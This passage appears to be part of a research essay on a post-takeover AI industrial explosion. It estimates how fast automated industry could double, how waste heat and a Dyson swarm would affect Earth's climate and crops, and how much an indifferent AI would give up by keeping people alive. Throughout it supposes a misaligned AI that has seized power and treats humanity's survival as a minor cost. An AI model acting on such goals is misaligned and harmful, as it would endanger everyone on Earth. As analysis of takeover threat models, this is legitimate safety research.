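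An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. By Binder's figures, the payback time is about 10 days for computing hardware, 29 for machine tools and 40 for oil and gas. In an economy that ran on electricity from ordinary solar farms, power generation would take 19 months, far longer than anything else, so energy would limit growth before other industries did.

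Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. In an interview with Forethought, Binder discussed why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy better. He has designed a solar power system that lasts only one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well. Robots would roll the film out over the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Iron-based batteries would store energy for the night, and aluminium lines would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

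Building all this would take about 900,000 joules for each watt of average supply. One watt is one joule a second, so the system would need 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to supply as much energy as was used to build it. Nearly two-thirds of the construction energy goes into the electrical equipment, mostly the long power lines. A system with no storage that used its power on the spot would need 1.7 days to produce the energy used to build it.

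The factories that make the panels and power lines also take energy to build. When an economy grows slowly, a factory can spread that energy over many years of production. When it grows quickly, most factories are new and have produced little so far, so each panel has to account for a larger share. Binder finds that the payback time becomes 10.4 + 154*g* days, where *g* is the growth rate per day. Setting *g* equal to 1 divided by this payback time gives

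154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1,

so *g* is at most 0.054 a day and energy supply takes at least 13 days to double.

Delays slow growth further. Smelters use energy days before the finished solar panel produces any, and a new aluminium smelter takes up to five weeks to build and heat up.

| What the limit includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| The same, with delays in processing materials | 9 days |
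| Energy to build the system and its factories, no delays | 13 days |
| System, factories and delays | 16 days |

Shipping and storage would add more to the doubling time. Binder considered four designs, with and without storage and with and without long power lines. Even with up to twelve days of waiting at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month. With factories as heavy as today's, the shortest doubling time would be 32 days.

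These limits account only for energy, and an actual economy could grow much more slowly. Nobody mass-produces the perovskite cells, and researchers have tested a key battery material for only hundreds of hours, though it must last a year in this design. Binder also relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories. The individual numbers could easily be wrong, but an error of a factor of ten in the total seems less likely, because the energy is spread over many ordinary materials such as steel, aluminium and plastic.

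### How many doublings to a star?

Growing from *P*₀ watts to *P* watts takes log₂(*P* / *P*₀) doublings. Humans now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. From that level, it would take about 13 doublings to match all the sunlight that reaches Earth and about 44 to match the Sun's whole output.

| Doubling time | 13 doublings | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 13 years | 44 years |
| Two weeks | 6 months | 20 months |
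| One year at first, halving after every three doublings until it reaches two weeks | 6 years | 7 years |

The last row assumes that production gets cheaper as an industry makes more. Based on records from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, and the row uses three. When growth speeds up like this, the first few doublings take most of the time, and the step from a planet's sunlight to a star's output takes only about a year. But those records cover ordinary industries over a limited range, and nobody knows whether the pattern would continue through a trillionfold expansion.

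A constant doubling time is unrealistic. The first doubling would probably be slower than later ones because the economy would have to change what it makes, and new technology could speed up the later ones. Growth would also run out of land. Covering all of Earth's land with Binder's panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is only eight doublings from today. Going further would require the oceans, another energy source or space, and waste heat might become a problem before then.

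Shipments between planets take months, so industry in space could double every two weeks only if each site made nearly everything it needed.

Limits to growth on Earth don't have to delay the swarm, though. The first collectors in the Mercury plan would produce only about one six-thousandth of the power people already use. The hard part is getting a complete set of self-copying factories to Mercury, and an AI could try this at any stage of growth on Earth.

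### Could something else hold it back?

Solar panels and power lines are simple compared with computer chips and robots, which depend on long chains of specialised suppliers. Binder accepts that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, and that their limits are harder to work out from basic physics.

Delays do far more damage when growth is fast. In a simple version of the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that would grow at rate *k* without delays grows at rate *g* when new equipment arrives after a delay *τ*, where

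*g* = *k e*^(−*gτ*).

Suppose every new machine has to wait three months for its chips. An economy that would otherwise double every year would take 14 months to double, and one that would otherwise double every two weeks would take seven weeks. Doublings of a few weeks therefore require an AI to speed up every slow and essential step, while doublings of about a year are possible even if many of those steps stay slow.

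Industry might grow faster if everything were smaller. An engineer who commented on the third part of the series argued that most industrial processes run five times faster when the machines are five times smaller, and estimated that a miniature economy would double in about five weeks. He noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

Mineral scarcity is a weaker objection early on. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is the exception, since there isn't enough to build an economy five times as large. Switching to solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

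But the mineral-by-mineral estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* stop at an economy ten times the present size, a little over three doublings. By then, miners would be digging ore that is about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder's solar power system would use up the 1.5 billion tonnes of known copper resources he lists by the time it covered a little over a quarter of the land. A better design could use less copper, but dozens of doublings would still require an AI to keep finding substitutes or get materials elsewhere.

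Some tasks might also be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in every 20, those who had done the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. Twentyfold growth is only about four doublings, so a task that could never be automated would end the expansion long before it reached the scale of a star, though it's hard to think of one that a superintelligence couldn't do.

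Regulation could slow growth, or people could decide not to allow it. Binder doubts that such limits would last, because a country that allowed automated industry would soon be much richer than those that didn't. He may underestimate how long governments can hold back a profitable technology. After a takeover, though, no government would have the power to do so.

Most economists expect AI to add no more than a few percentage points to growth. In 2024 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise American output by about 1% over ten years. Binder replies that such forecasts assume AI won't be able to do all human work. He admits that the assumption may be right, but says it is a claim about technology rather than economics.

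The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. What a superintelligence could do after a takeover depends mostly on what is possible, because such an AI could by definition do the work that Acemoglu expects to remain with people. The speed is still uncertain. Real factories have used the methods behind estimates that industry could double in about a year, but nobody has built the designs it would need to double in a few weeks.

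### Data centres in orbit

Companies have already started putting AI computers in space to run on sunlight. Google launched a prototype satellite on 1 October 2026 as part of Project Suncatcher, its project on computing in orbit. Google built the satellite with the satellite company Planet, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). It carries four of Google's AI chips and has solar panels rated at about one kilowatt, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. Google wants to see how well the chips withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them.

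Orbit is attractive for solar power because some satellites are almost always in sunlight. According to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026), Google says solar panels there can generate up to eight times as much power as on the ground. But launches now cost $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, and Google thinks orbital data centres could become feasible around 2035 if that price falls to about $200.

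SpaceX has much larger plans. The company applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator. SpaceX called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The regulator approved the plan, now named Starmind, on 25 November. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business and the American Astronomical Society were among those who had asked the regulator to refuse, and that the objections included the risk of collisions.

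SpaceX had not launched any Starmind satellites when it got approval. It hopes to launch the first in the third quarter of 2027, according to Space.com's *Green light for Starmind*. The licence gives it until November 2033. Since 1957, people have launched only about 28,000 satellites. SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry up to 60 of the company's newest internet satellites, which should last about five years each. If the same figures applied to Starmind, a million satellites would take nearly 17,000 launches, and replacing them as they wore out would take nine launches a day.

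Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would supply at most 250 gigawatts, about four and a half times what the world's data centres used on average in 2025. That would hugely increase computing, but 250 gigawatts rates only 0.54 on the Kardashev scale. The Sun's output is 1.5 million billion times larger, so reaching it would take about 50 doublings.

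Adding more satellites around Earth couldn't close that gap. SpaceX applied for orbits up to 2,000 kilometres high. If satellites filled all the space up to that height and caught all the sunlight entering it, they would collect about 1.7 times as much as Earth does, still less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A swarm would need collectors in orbit around the Sun, and far more of them than rockets could plausibly lift from Earth. Google and SpaceX are testing whether computers can run cheaply in orbit, but neither project includes factories in space to build more satellites.

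## What would the expansion do to conditions on Earth?

After thirteen doublings, industry would use about as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so people couldn't survive all thirteen doublings if the factories stayed on Earth.

### How much heat Earth can take

Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest. It absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, day and night. Earth's temperature stays roughly steady because it radiates about as much as it absorbs.

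Suppose industry releases extra heat equal to 1% of that absorbed sunlight. This is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 60 times present energy use. Earth then has to radiate 1% more, and since radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1%. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin, so the warming is

255 × (1.01^¼ − 1) ≈ 0.6 kelvin.

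This leaves out climate feedbacks. The most important is that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Scaling from the warming caused by carbon dioxide accounts for these feedbacks. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms the surface by 3 kelvin. Industrial heat at the 1% level is 2.4 watts per square metre, so in proportion it would cause about 1.8 kelvin of warming.

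Present energy use is nowhere near this level. It releases about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from human-made greenhouse gases, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They studied what would happen to a planet like Earth if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing exponentially. Their formula for the warming is

Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *Q* / *F*)^¼ − 1],

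where *T*₀ is the present surface temperature of 288 kelvin, *Q* the industrial heat per square metre and *F* the absorbed sunlight per square metre. It gives 0.7 kelvin for the 1% case instead of 0.6, because it applies the percentage to the surface temperature. A two-layer model of Earth in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) gives 0.8.

The table applies Balbi and Lingam's formula to larger amounts of heat.

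| Heat added (watts) | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today | Warming without feedbacks (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 550 | 9.1 | 6 |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4,600 | 12.2 | 42 |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 12,000 | 13.5 | 85 |

Balbi and Lingam take 6 kelvin of warming as one danger level because ecological models suggest that this much rapid warming could collapse biodiversity worldwide. At 12 kelvin, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. In the fourth row, the surface reaches about 330 kelvin, or 57°C. At roughly that temperature, many models show a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to break it apart. The hydrogen escapes into space and the planet gradually loses its oceans. The last row is the "Kelvin Limit" of *AI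 Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), where the surface reaches 100°C. This limit is a poor measure of how much industry people could live with, because the heat would kill them well before the surface reached that temperature.

The formula is reasonable for small amounts of heat. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of the heat that industry might release in the United States and western Europe by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 kelvin of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. The comparison is a loose test because winds carry heat out of a region but not off the planet.

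The formula underestimates warming for larger amounts because it holds the atmosphere fixed and so leaves out the extra water vapour. If feedbacks worked as they do for carbon dioxide, warming would reach each of the 6 and 12 kelvin levels almost one and a half doublings earlier.

There is also a limit to how much heat Earth can radiate to space. Once the air is warm and wet enough, heating the surface further hardly increases the radiation that escapes, because the added water vapour absorbs it. The limit for such an atmosphere is calculated to be roughly 280 to 300 watts per square metre. Earth already radiates 238, so it could radiate only 40 to 60 more, or 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ watts across its whole surface. Industry would reach this level after ten or eleven doublings. If it stayed above the limit, Earth would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated, so the planet could not stabilise at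 the 42 kelvin of warming in the fourth row.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that a species could reach a Kardashev number of at most 0.85 to 0.9 on its home planet before the planet lost its oceans, but this seems to be a mistake. A rating of 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, which by their own formula would warm Earth by only 0.6 kelvin. They probably entered sunlight as a multiple of what Earth receives, when the equation needs watts per square metre. With those units, the equation gives about 1.2 for a planet that starts at the cold outer edge of the Sun's habitable zone. Earth starts much closer to the hot edge, so its limit is lower, at about 1.03 to 1.05.

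### How soon the heat would build up

With ordinary economic growth, these limits are a problem for the distant future. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing at 1% a year from its level in 1800 would heat the planet dangerously within roughly 1,000 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) gives the same figure as the table for 12 kelvin of warming, 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, and projects that energy use would reach that level in 2370 if growth continues at 2% a year. An automated industry that doubled every year would reach it in about ten years.

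The oceans would delay the warming, but not by much if industry doubled every two weeks. At 20 watts per square metre, the top 100 metres of the sea would warm by about 1.5 kelvin in the first year, while the deep ocean would take centuries to warm. But at that rate of doubling, industry's heat would grow 250-fold in another four months.

Boiling the oceans, the scenario in The Listener's review, would take far more power. Heating all the world's seawater to 100°C and turning it to steam takes about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Fusing the deuterium in seawater could supply about 4,000 times that much energy. An AI that released 10¹⁷ watts of excess heat would need more than 1,000 years to boil the oceans. To finish in one year, it would need nearly 700 times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. People would die of the heat long before the oceans boiled, so the early warming is what matters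 to them.

### Where the energy comes from

The table's figures hold if all the energy is new to Earth's surface. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels add new energy because they release what would otherwise have stayed stored. Power beamed down from collectors in space does too, because most of the sunlight they catch would have missed the planet. Wind and water power add almost no heat directly, but there isn't enough of either for many doublings.

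Solar panels mostly redirect heat that would have reached Earth anyway, but they still warm the planet if they are darker than what they cover. If a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight covers desert sand that reflected 40%, an extra 30% of the sunlight is absorbed. If the panel turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity, it adds 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. Over dark forest, which reflects about as little as the panel, it adds almost nothing. A nuclear plant adds about 3 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, because it releases two joules of waste heat and the electricity itself becomes heat when used.

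Balbi and Lingam express this as

*Q* = *P* (*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ),

where *P* is the sunlight that the panels absorb, *A* the share of sunlight that the planet reflects and *A*ₛ the share that the panels reflect. With perfectly black panels on Earth, the extra heat is 30% of the energy collected. They count this as a minimum because real panels waste much of the energy they absorb. But in another way the formula exaggerates, since it treats the planet's whole reflectivity as if it belonged to the ground. Clouds and air do about three-quarters of the reflecting, and panels underneath them can't prevent that. For panels that cover all the land and reflect 10%, the formula gives about 6 kelvin of warming. Counting only what the ground reflects, the figure is nearer 2, before feedbacks.

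The more serious problem with solar power is land use. Binder's panels would cover 40% of the Earth's land seven doublings from today, while farms and pastures now take up about a third. The panels are opaque films pinned to the ground, so nothing would grow under them. An AI could start with deserts, but one more doubling would take nearly all the remaining land.

Choosing solar over nuclear power therefore doesn't avoid the problem for long. Farmland runs out after seven or eight doublings with solar power, while the heat from nuclear power becomes dangerous after eight or nine.

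The expansion would bring the damage from fossil fuels sooner, but it would also use them up sooner. The proven reserves would release about 3.5 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the air contains now. An industry that ran only on these fuels and doubled every year would burn them all in about six years. Burning them all would nearly double the carbon dioxide in the air and eventually warm the planet by about 3 kelvin more. People could survive that, though it would do great harm, but the direct heat from the next few doublings would be more dangerous.

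### Could an AI cool the planet while it grew?

Balbi and Lingam mention several ways to offset industrial heat by reducing the sunlight Earth absorbs, including reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and moving the planet further from the Sun. Cutting absorbed sunlight by 10% would offset 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts of industrial heat, slightly more than the amount that would cause 6 kelvin of warming.

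But this can't go on for long. If shades blocked all the sunlight, industry could release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts without warming Earth. That is only three to four doublings past the 6-kelvin level, and plants would have no daylight.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a species whose energy use keeps growing. It may destroy itself, stop increasing its energy use, or move its industry into space, where it has far more room to get rid of heat. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would eventually move into space, because it could not use a star's output on a planet. The heat limit makes this expansion more likely, but it does not force the AI to leave before Earth becomes uninhabitable, because machines can work at temperatures that would kill people.

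### Would a swarm inside Earth's orbit freeze the planet?

A swarm that enclosed the Sun simply to run computers or factories would probably not cause Earth to freeze.

Wright points out that a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would give off as much energy as it receives. If this energy left as heat, evenly in all directions, 1,361 watts would still pass through each square metre at Earth's distance. Earth would receive it as infrared from a dark object spanning about 45 degrees of the sky, compared with half a degree for the Sun today.

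It is harder to predict how this would affect the surface temperature, because two effects would change it in opposite directions. Clouds and ice reflect a lot of visible light but absorb most infrared, so Earth would absorb more of the energy that reached it. If Earth absorbed all of that energy and the greenhouse effect stayed as strong as it is now, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 41°C.

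The greenhouse effect would not stay that strong, though. It works because sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the ground, while the air slows the escape of heat from the ground. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and clouds would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high in the atmosphere, where it could escape without warming the ground. With no greenhouse effect at all, the average temperature would be about 5°C. The real figure would probably lie between these two estimates, and finding it would take a full climate model. At 5°C the poles and much of the middle latitudes would freeze, but the tropical oceans would not.

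This result depends on the direction in which energy leaves the swarm, because the balance fixes only the amount. Earth would get very little if the swarm radiated most of its heat above and below the plane in which the planets orbit, beamed the power to distant spacecraft, or used it to lift gas off the Sun. Earth's temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the energy it receives, so losing a third of that energy would cool it by about 10%, or close to 30 kelvin, and freeze most of the surface. If nine-tenths went elsewhere, even the warmer of the two estimates would fall to about −97°C.

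In that case the land would freeze within weeks. The top 100 metres of the sea would cool by about 18 kelvin a year at first, so ice would cover most of the oceans within a year or so. The water underneath would take centuries to freeze, because ice is a good insulator.

An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to choose or avoid a design that kept Earth warm. Earth could therefore freeze, as is commonly claimed, but enclosing the Sun does not imply that it would.

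### Why crops would fail anyway

Plants would die even if the temperature stayed comfortable. They use light with wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 microns, but a swarm at Mercury's distance would be at about 630 kelvin and would radiate most strongly at 4.6 microns, in the infrared. A photon (a single packet of light) at that wavelength carries about a seventh of the energy of a photon of red light. A leaf can't combine seven weak photons to do the work of one strong one, so extra infrared would not help.

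Only about one part in 25 billion of the swarm's radiation would have a wavelength short enough for plants to use, which would give them less than a ten-thousandth of the light of a full moon. A smaller swarm, at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, would be at 1,240 kelvin and glow a dull orange, but plants would still get only about a ten-thousandth of the light they now get from the Sun. That might be enough for some deep-water algae, but not for wheat or rice.

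Unless the AI left a gap for Earth's sunlight, nearly all food production would stop. The world's grain stocks would last about four months at normal consumption. Livestock and fish would keep some people alive for longer, but these also depend on plants or algae. People could grow food under electric lamps, but this would take a lot of power. People need about 10¹² watts of energy in their food, and lamps and crops together turn perhaps 1% of the electricity into edible energy, so feeding everyone would take about 10¹⁴ watts. This is about five times all the energy that people use today, and after a takeover people would have to get it from the AI.

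People would not run out of oxygen. The air holds so much oxygen that if every living thing on Earth died and rotted, the decay would use up less than 1% of it. Reduced rainfall might be a bigger problem, because water now evaporates as sunlight warms the ground and the sea. If most of the incoming heat stopped in the upper air, less water would evaporate and less rain would fall.

If the number of collectors doubled every eight months, as in the Mercury plan, the swarm would take 4.4 years to go from blocking 1% of the Sun's light to blocking all of it, and more than half of that dimming would happen in the last eight months. If the heat limit on Mercury limited the AI to building 0.07% of the sphere each year, sunlight on Earth would take about 140 years to fall by 10%.

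### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet, so plants could keep growing, but Earth could overheat. Earth now cools by radiating heat into space, which is close to absolute zero. If the swarm formed a complete sphere, its warm inner surface would radiate heat back toward Earth.

Peters calculated that a complete sphere of solar panels outside Earth's orbit would raise Earth's temperature by 140 kelvin, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A simple check supports this figure for a sphere not far outside the orbit. A complete black sphere at 1.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun would be about 359 kelvin, and its heat would warm Earth by about 140 kelvin under Balbi and Lingam's formula.

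A bigger sphere would be cooler, but by the same calculation, one at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would still warm Earth by about 65 kelvin. Earth would then absorb more than 500 watts per square metre, well above what a moist atmosphere can radiate to space, so the oceans would evaporate. A complete sphere would have to be nearly 12 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, beyond Saturn, to cause less than 3 kelvin of warming.

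Peters's compromise, the partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would cover 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun, according to pv magazine. Peters finds that it would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. If the panels radiated equally from both faces, the warming would be about 10 kelvin, but the design calls for a black outer surface, which would send more of the heat away from Earth. This may explain why Peters's figure is lower.

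Peters does not think even this would be harmless. Of the spheres in the study, only one outside Earth's orbit could keep the panels efficient and let life on Earth continue, but it would need a system to control the planet's temperature. A misaligned AI would build that system only if doing so served its goals. It would also have little reason to use the extra material for a swarm that far out unless it was limited to something like silicon cells.

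### Which danger would come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Soares that the damage rapid industrialisation would do to Earth's climate is much more important than a Dyson sphere, and easier to believe. His argument fits the numbers if the AI's industry grows on Earth before it moves into space.

| Doublings from today | Power in use (watts) | What happens on Earth |
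|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | If the power is solar, panels cover 40% of the land |
| 8 to 9 | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | If it is nuclear or beamed from space, the planet warms by 6 kelvin |
| 10 to 11 | 2 to 3 × 10¹⁶ | The air can no longer shed the heat, and the oceans begin to evaporate |
| 38 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | A swarm inside Earth's orbit dims the Sun by 1% |
| 43 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | It dims the Sun by half |
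| 44 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Daylight ends |

Industrial growth would make Earth's climate unlivable nearly 30 doublings before a swarm noticeably dimmed the Sun. If industry doubled every year, Earth would become uninhabitable in about ten years, and the Sun would noticeably dim nearly 30 years after that. If it doubled every two weeks, the gap would be about a year. In both cases, nobody would be left on an unprotected Earth by the time the Sun went dark.

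This order depends on the AI staying on Earth for the first ten doublings, but it might send self-copying factories to Mercury before then. People might then notice little change in the climate for decades, and the loss of sunlight would be their first disaster. An AI in a hurry would be more likely to expand on Earth and in space at once, since Earth already has mines, power stations and factories, and every month of growth there would add to what it could send into space.

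## How little would it cost to keep people alive, and would an indifferent AI pay it?

An AI that enclosed the Sun could keep daylight on Earth by leaving a gap in its swarm. Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so the AI would have to give up at least that fraction. A simple gap would let out far more light, because the Sun appears as a disc in the sky, not a point.

### The size of the gap

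Suppose the swarm orbits at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A hole 4,900 kilometres across would give the whole Earth normal sunlight only if the Sun were a point. Because the Sun is so wide, people would see only a speck of its surface through the hole. Noon would be about 30,000 times dimmer than it is now, like the light half an hour after sunset.

For everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun, the hole has to be as wide as the bundle of straight lines joining the Sun's disc to Earth's. The bundle narrows steadily on its way to Earth. At a distance *s* from the Sun, its radius is

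*h* = *R*⁎ + (*R* − *R*⁎)(*s* / *d*),

where *R*⁎ is the Sun's radius, *R* is Earth's radius and *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun. At Mercury's distance, *s*/*d* is 0.387 and *h* is about 429,000 kilometres. The hole's share of the swarm's surface is then

(*h* / 2*s*)² = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

about 30,000 times the minimum.

The hole also has to follow Earth, which takes a year to orbit the Sun, while collectors at Mercury's distance take 88 days. A collector in Earth's orbital plane would pass between Earth and the Sun once every 116 days, taking almost seven hours to cross. It could turn edge-on for those hours to let the light past. The AI would then lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its collecting power on average, plus the energy needed to turn the collectors.

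A cruder method is to keep a permanent band clear all the way round, along Earth's orbital plane. The band would take up *h*/*s*, or about 0.7%, of the surface. Every orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing or, instead of orbiting, be held up by the pressure of sunlight, as in a Dyson bubble.

Either way, the AI could recover most of the loss. The light that passes through the moving hole spreads out to a patch about 4.4 million kilometres wide at Earth's distance, and Earth catches only one part in 30,000 of it. Collectors around and beyond Earth could catch the rest. Covering the whole patch would add about 0.04% to the swarm's area. With enough care, the loss could therefore come close to Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but that figure is the minimum, and simply leaving a hole would lose more.

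For Earth to stay habitable, the AI would also have to direct most of the swarm's waste heat away from it. A complete swarm that radiated its heat evenly would send Earth as much power in infrared as the Sun now sends in sunlight. With the gap letting sunlight through, Earth would get both. It would absorb around 580 watts per square metre, about twice what a warm, moist atmosphere can radiate to space, and the oceans would evaporate. Even to limit warming to 6 kelvin before feedbacks, the AI would have to cut the infrared reaching Earth by about 94%. It might do this by pointing its radiators above and below the plane of the planets. That would probably take more radiator material, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

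### What people need if Earth goes dark

An AI could keep people alive without preserving Earth as it is. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so powering everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky's figure covers the energy in the food that bodies burn, but growing the food takes much more. Feeding everyone with crops grown under lamps would take about 10¹⁴ watts, more than 100 times that figure. A digital copy of a person would need no crops. If it could run on the 20 watts that a brain uses, eight billion copies would need 160 gigawatts, but nobody knows how to make such a copy or how much power it would take.

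| What the AI provides | Power given up (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight through a permanent band | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| Daylight through a moving hole | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Daylight, with collectors catching all the light that misses Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shelters with food grown under lamps | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Energy for human bodies alone | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
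| Digital copies at 20 watts each | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Preserving the planet also means leaving its material alone. Earth has about 1/450 of the total mass of the planets, a much larger fraction than its share of the sunlight. This would be a noticeable loss to an AI short of rock and metal, but one that could build its swarm from Mercury or the asteroids might not need Earth for a long time.

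### The price of delay

Keeping Earth livable might also slow the AI down. It would have to limit the heat its factories released on Earth, and might have to move into space with less industry than it could otherwise have built.

An AI that wants distant galaxies loses some of them by waiting, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of range. The standard measure of this loss is the share it represents of all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts it at about one part in five billion a year.

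His figure is easy to check. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This limit shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3 / 16.5 billion each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. The proportion is about the same for slower spacecraft that travel faster than a few percent of the speed of light.

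Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would destroy all life that began on Earth. In his reply, Christiano guessed that the delay from keeping people alive would be "more like a month than a year". He thought killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that it would reduce the resources AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

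| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ |

Ord's figure supports both estimates. The AI would lose one part in 60 billion by waiting a month, and a billionth by waiting five years. Christiano's lower figure of a trillionth corresponds to a delay of less than two days.

The one-month delay is a guess, and the real figure depends on how fast industry grows. If an AI stopped expanding on Earth after six doublings instead of ten, when its heat would warm the planet by 0.7 kelvin before feedbacks, it would give up at most four doublings. Those would take eight weeks at two weeks each, or four years at a year each. A year per doubling is much slower than Christiano or Redwood Research expect, but the loss from a four-year delay would still be less than a billionth. The real delay would be shorter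 if factories in space were growing in the meantime.

These fractions are tiny, but the total is vast. About three galaxies move out of reach every year, so a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy and probably billions of stars. Leaving daylight for Earth would mean giving up half a billionth of one star's light. For an AI that aims to expand beyond the Sun, delay is therefore by far the larger loss, as Redwood Research says.

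For an AI that wanted only the Sun, the order is reversed, because a month's delay would waste less light than a permanent gap in the collectors. The Sun has about five billion years of steady burning left, so a month's delay would waste one part in 60 billion of its remaining light. Keeping the smallest possible gap open for as long as the Sun shines would waste as much as waiting two years. A moving hole with no outer collectors behind it would waste as much as waiting almost 70,000 years.

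An impatient AI would lose far more from delay. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about one part in 1,200, or 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Redwood Research gives impatience as one reason a very slight wish to keep people alive might not be enough, but adds that impatient AIs would be less interested in a takeover and more willing to accept deals from humans.

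### What a very small budget would buy

Christiano equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with about $100 a year. A billionth would then be about $100,000 a year, shared among all humans.

An AI willing to use a very small share of its resources to keep people alive might still not preserve Earth. Redwood Research ranks three ways of keeping people alive by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take less, and keeping only digital copies might take a trillionth or even less. An AI could therefore boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere without letting people die out.

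An AI would give up few resources by sheltering people, because doing so would delay it only slightly. After eight doublings, at about the point where industrial heat becomes dangerous, industry would use around 5 × 10¹⁵ watts. Lamps to grow food for everyone would use 2% of that. Setting aside 2% of an industry that doubles every two weeks would delay its growth by about ten hours, which would lose the AI some 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the resources it could reach. This estimate covers only the power for the lamps. Building homes for eight billion people and moving them there would take longer, but the delay could last several weeks before it matched the month that Christiano allows for protecting Earth.

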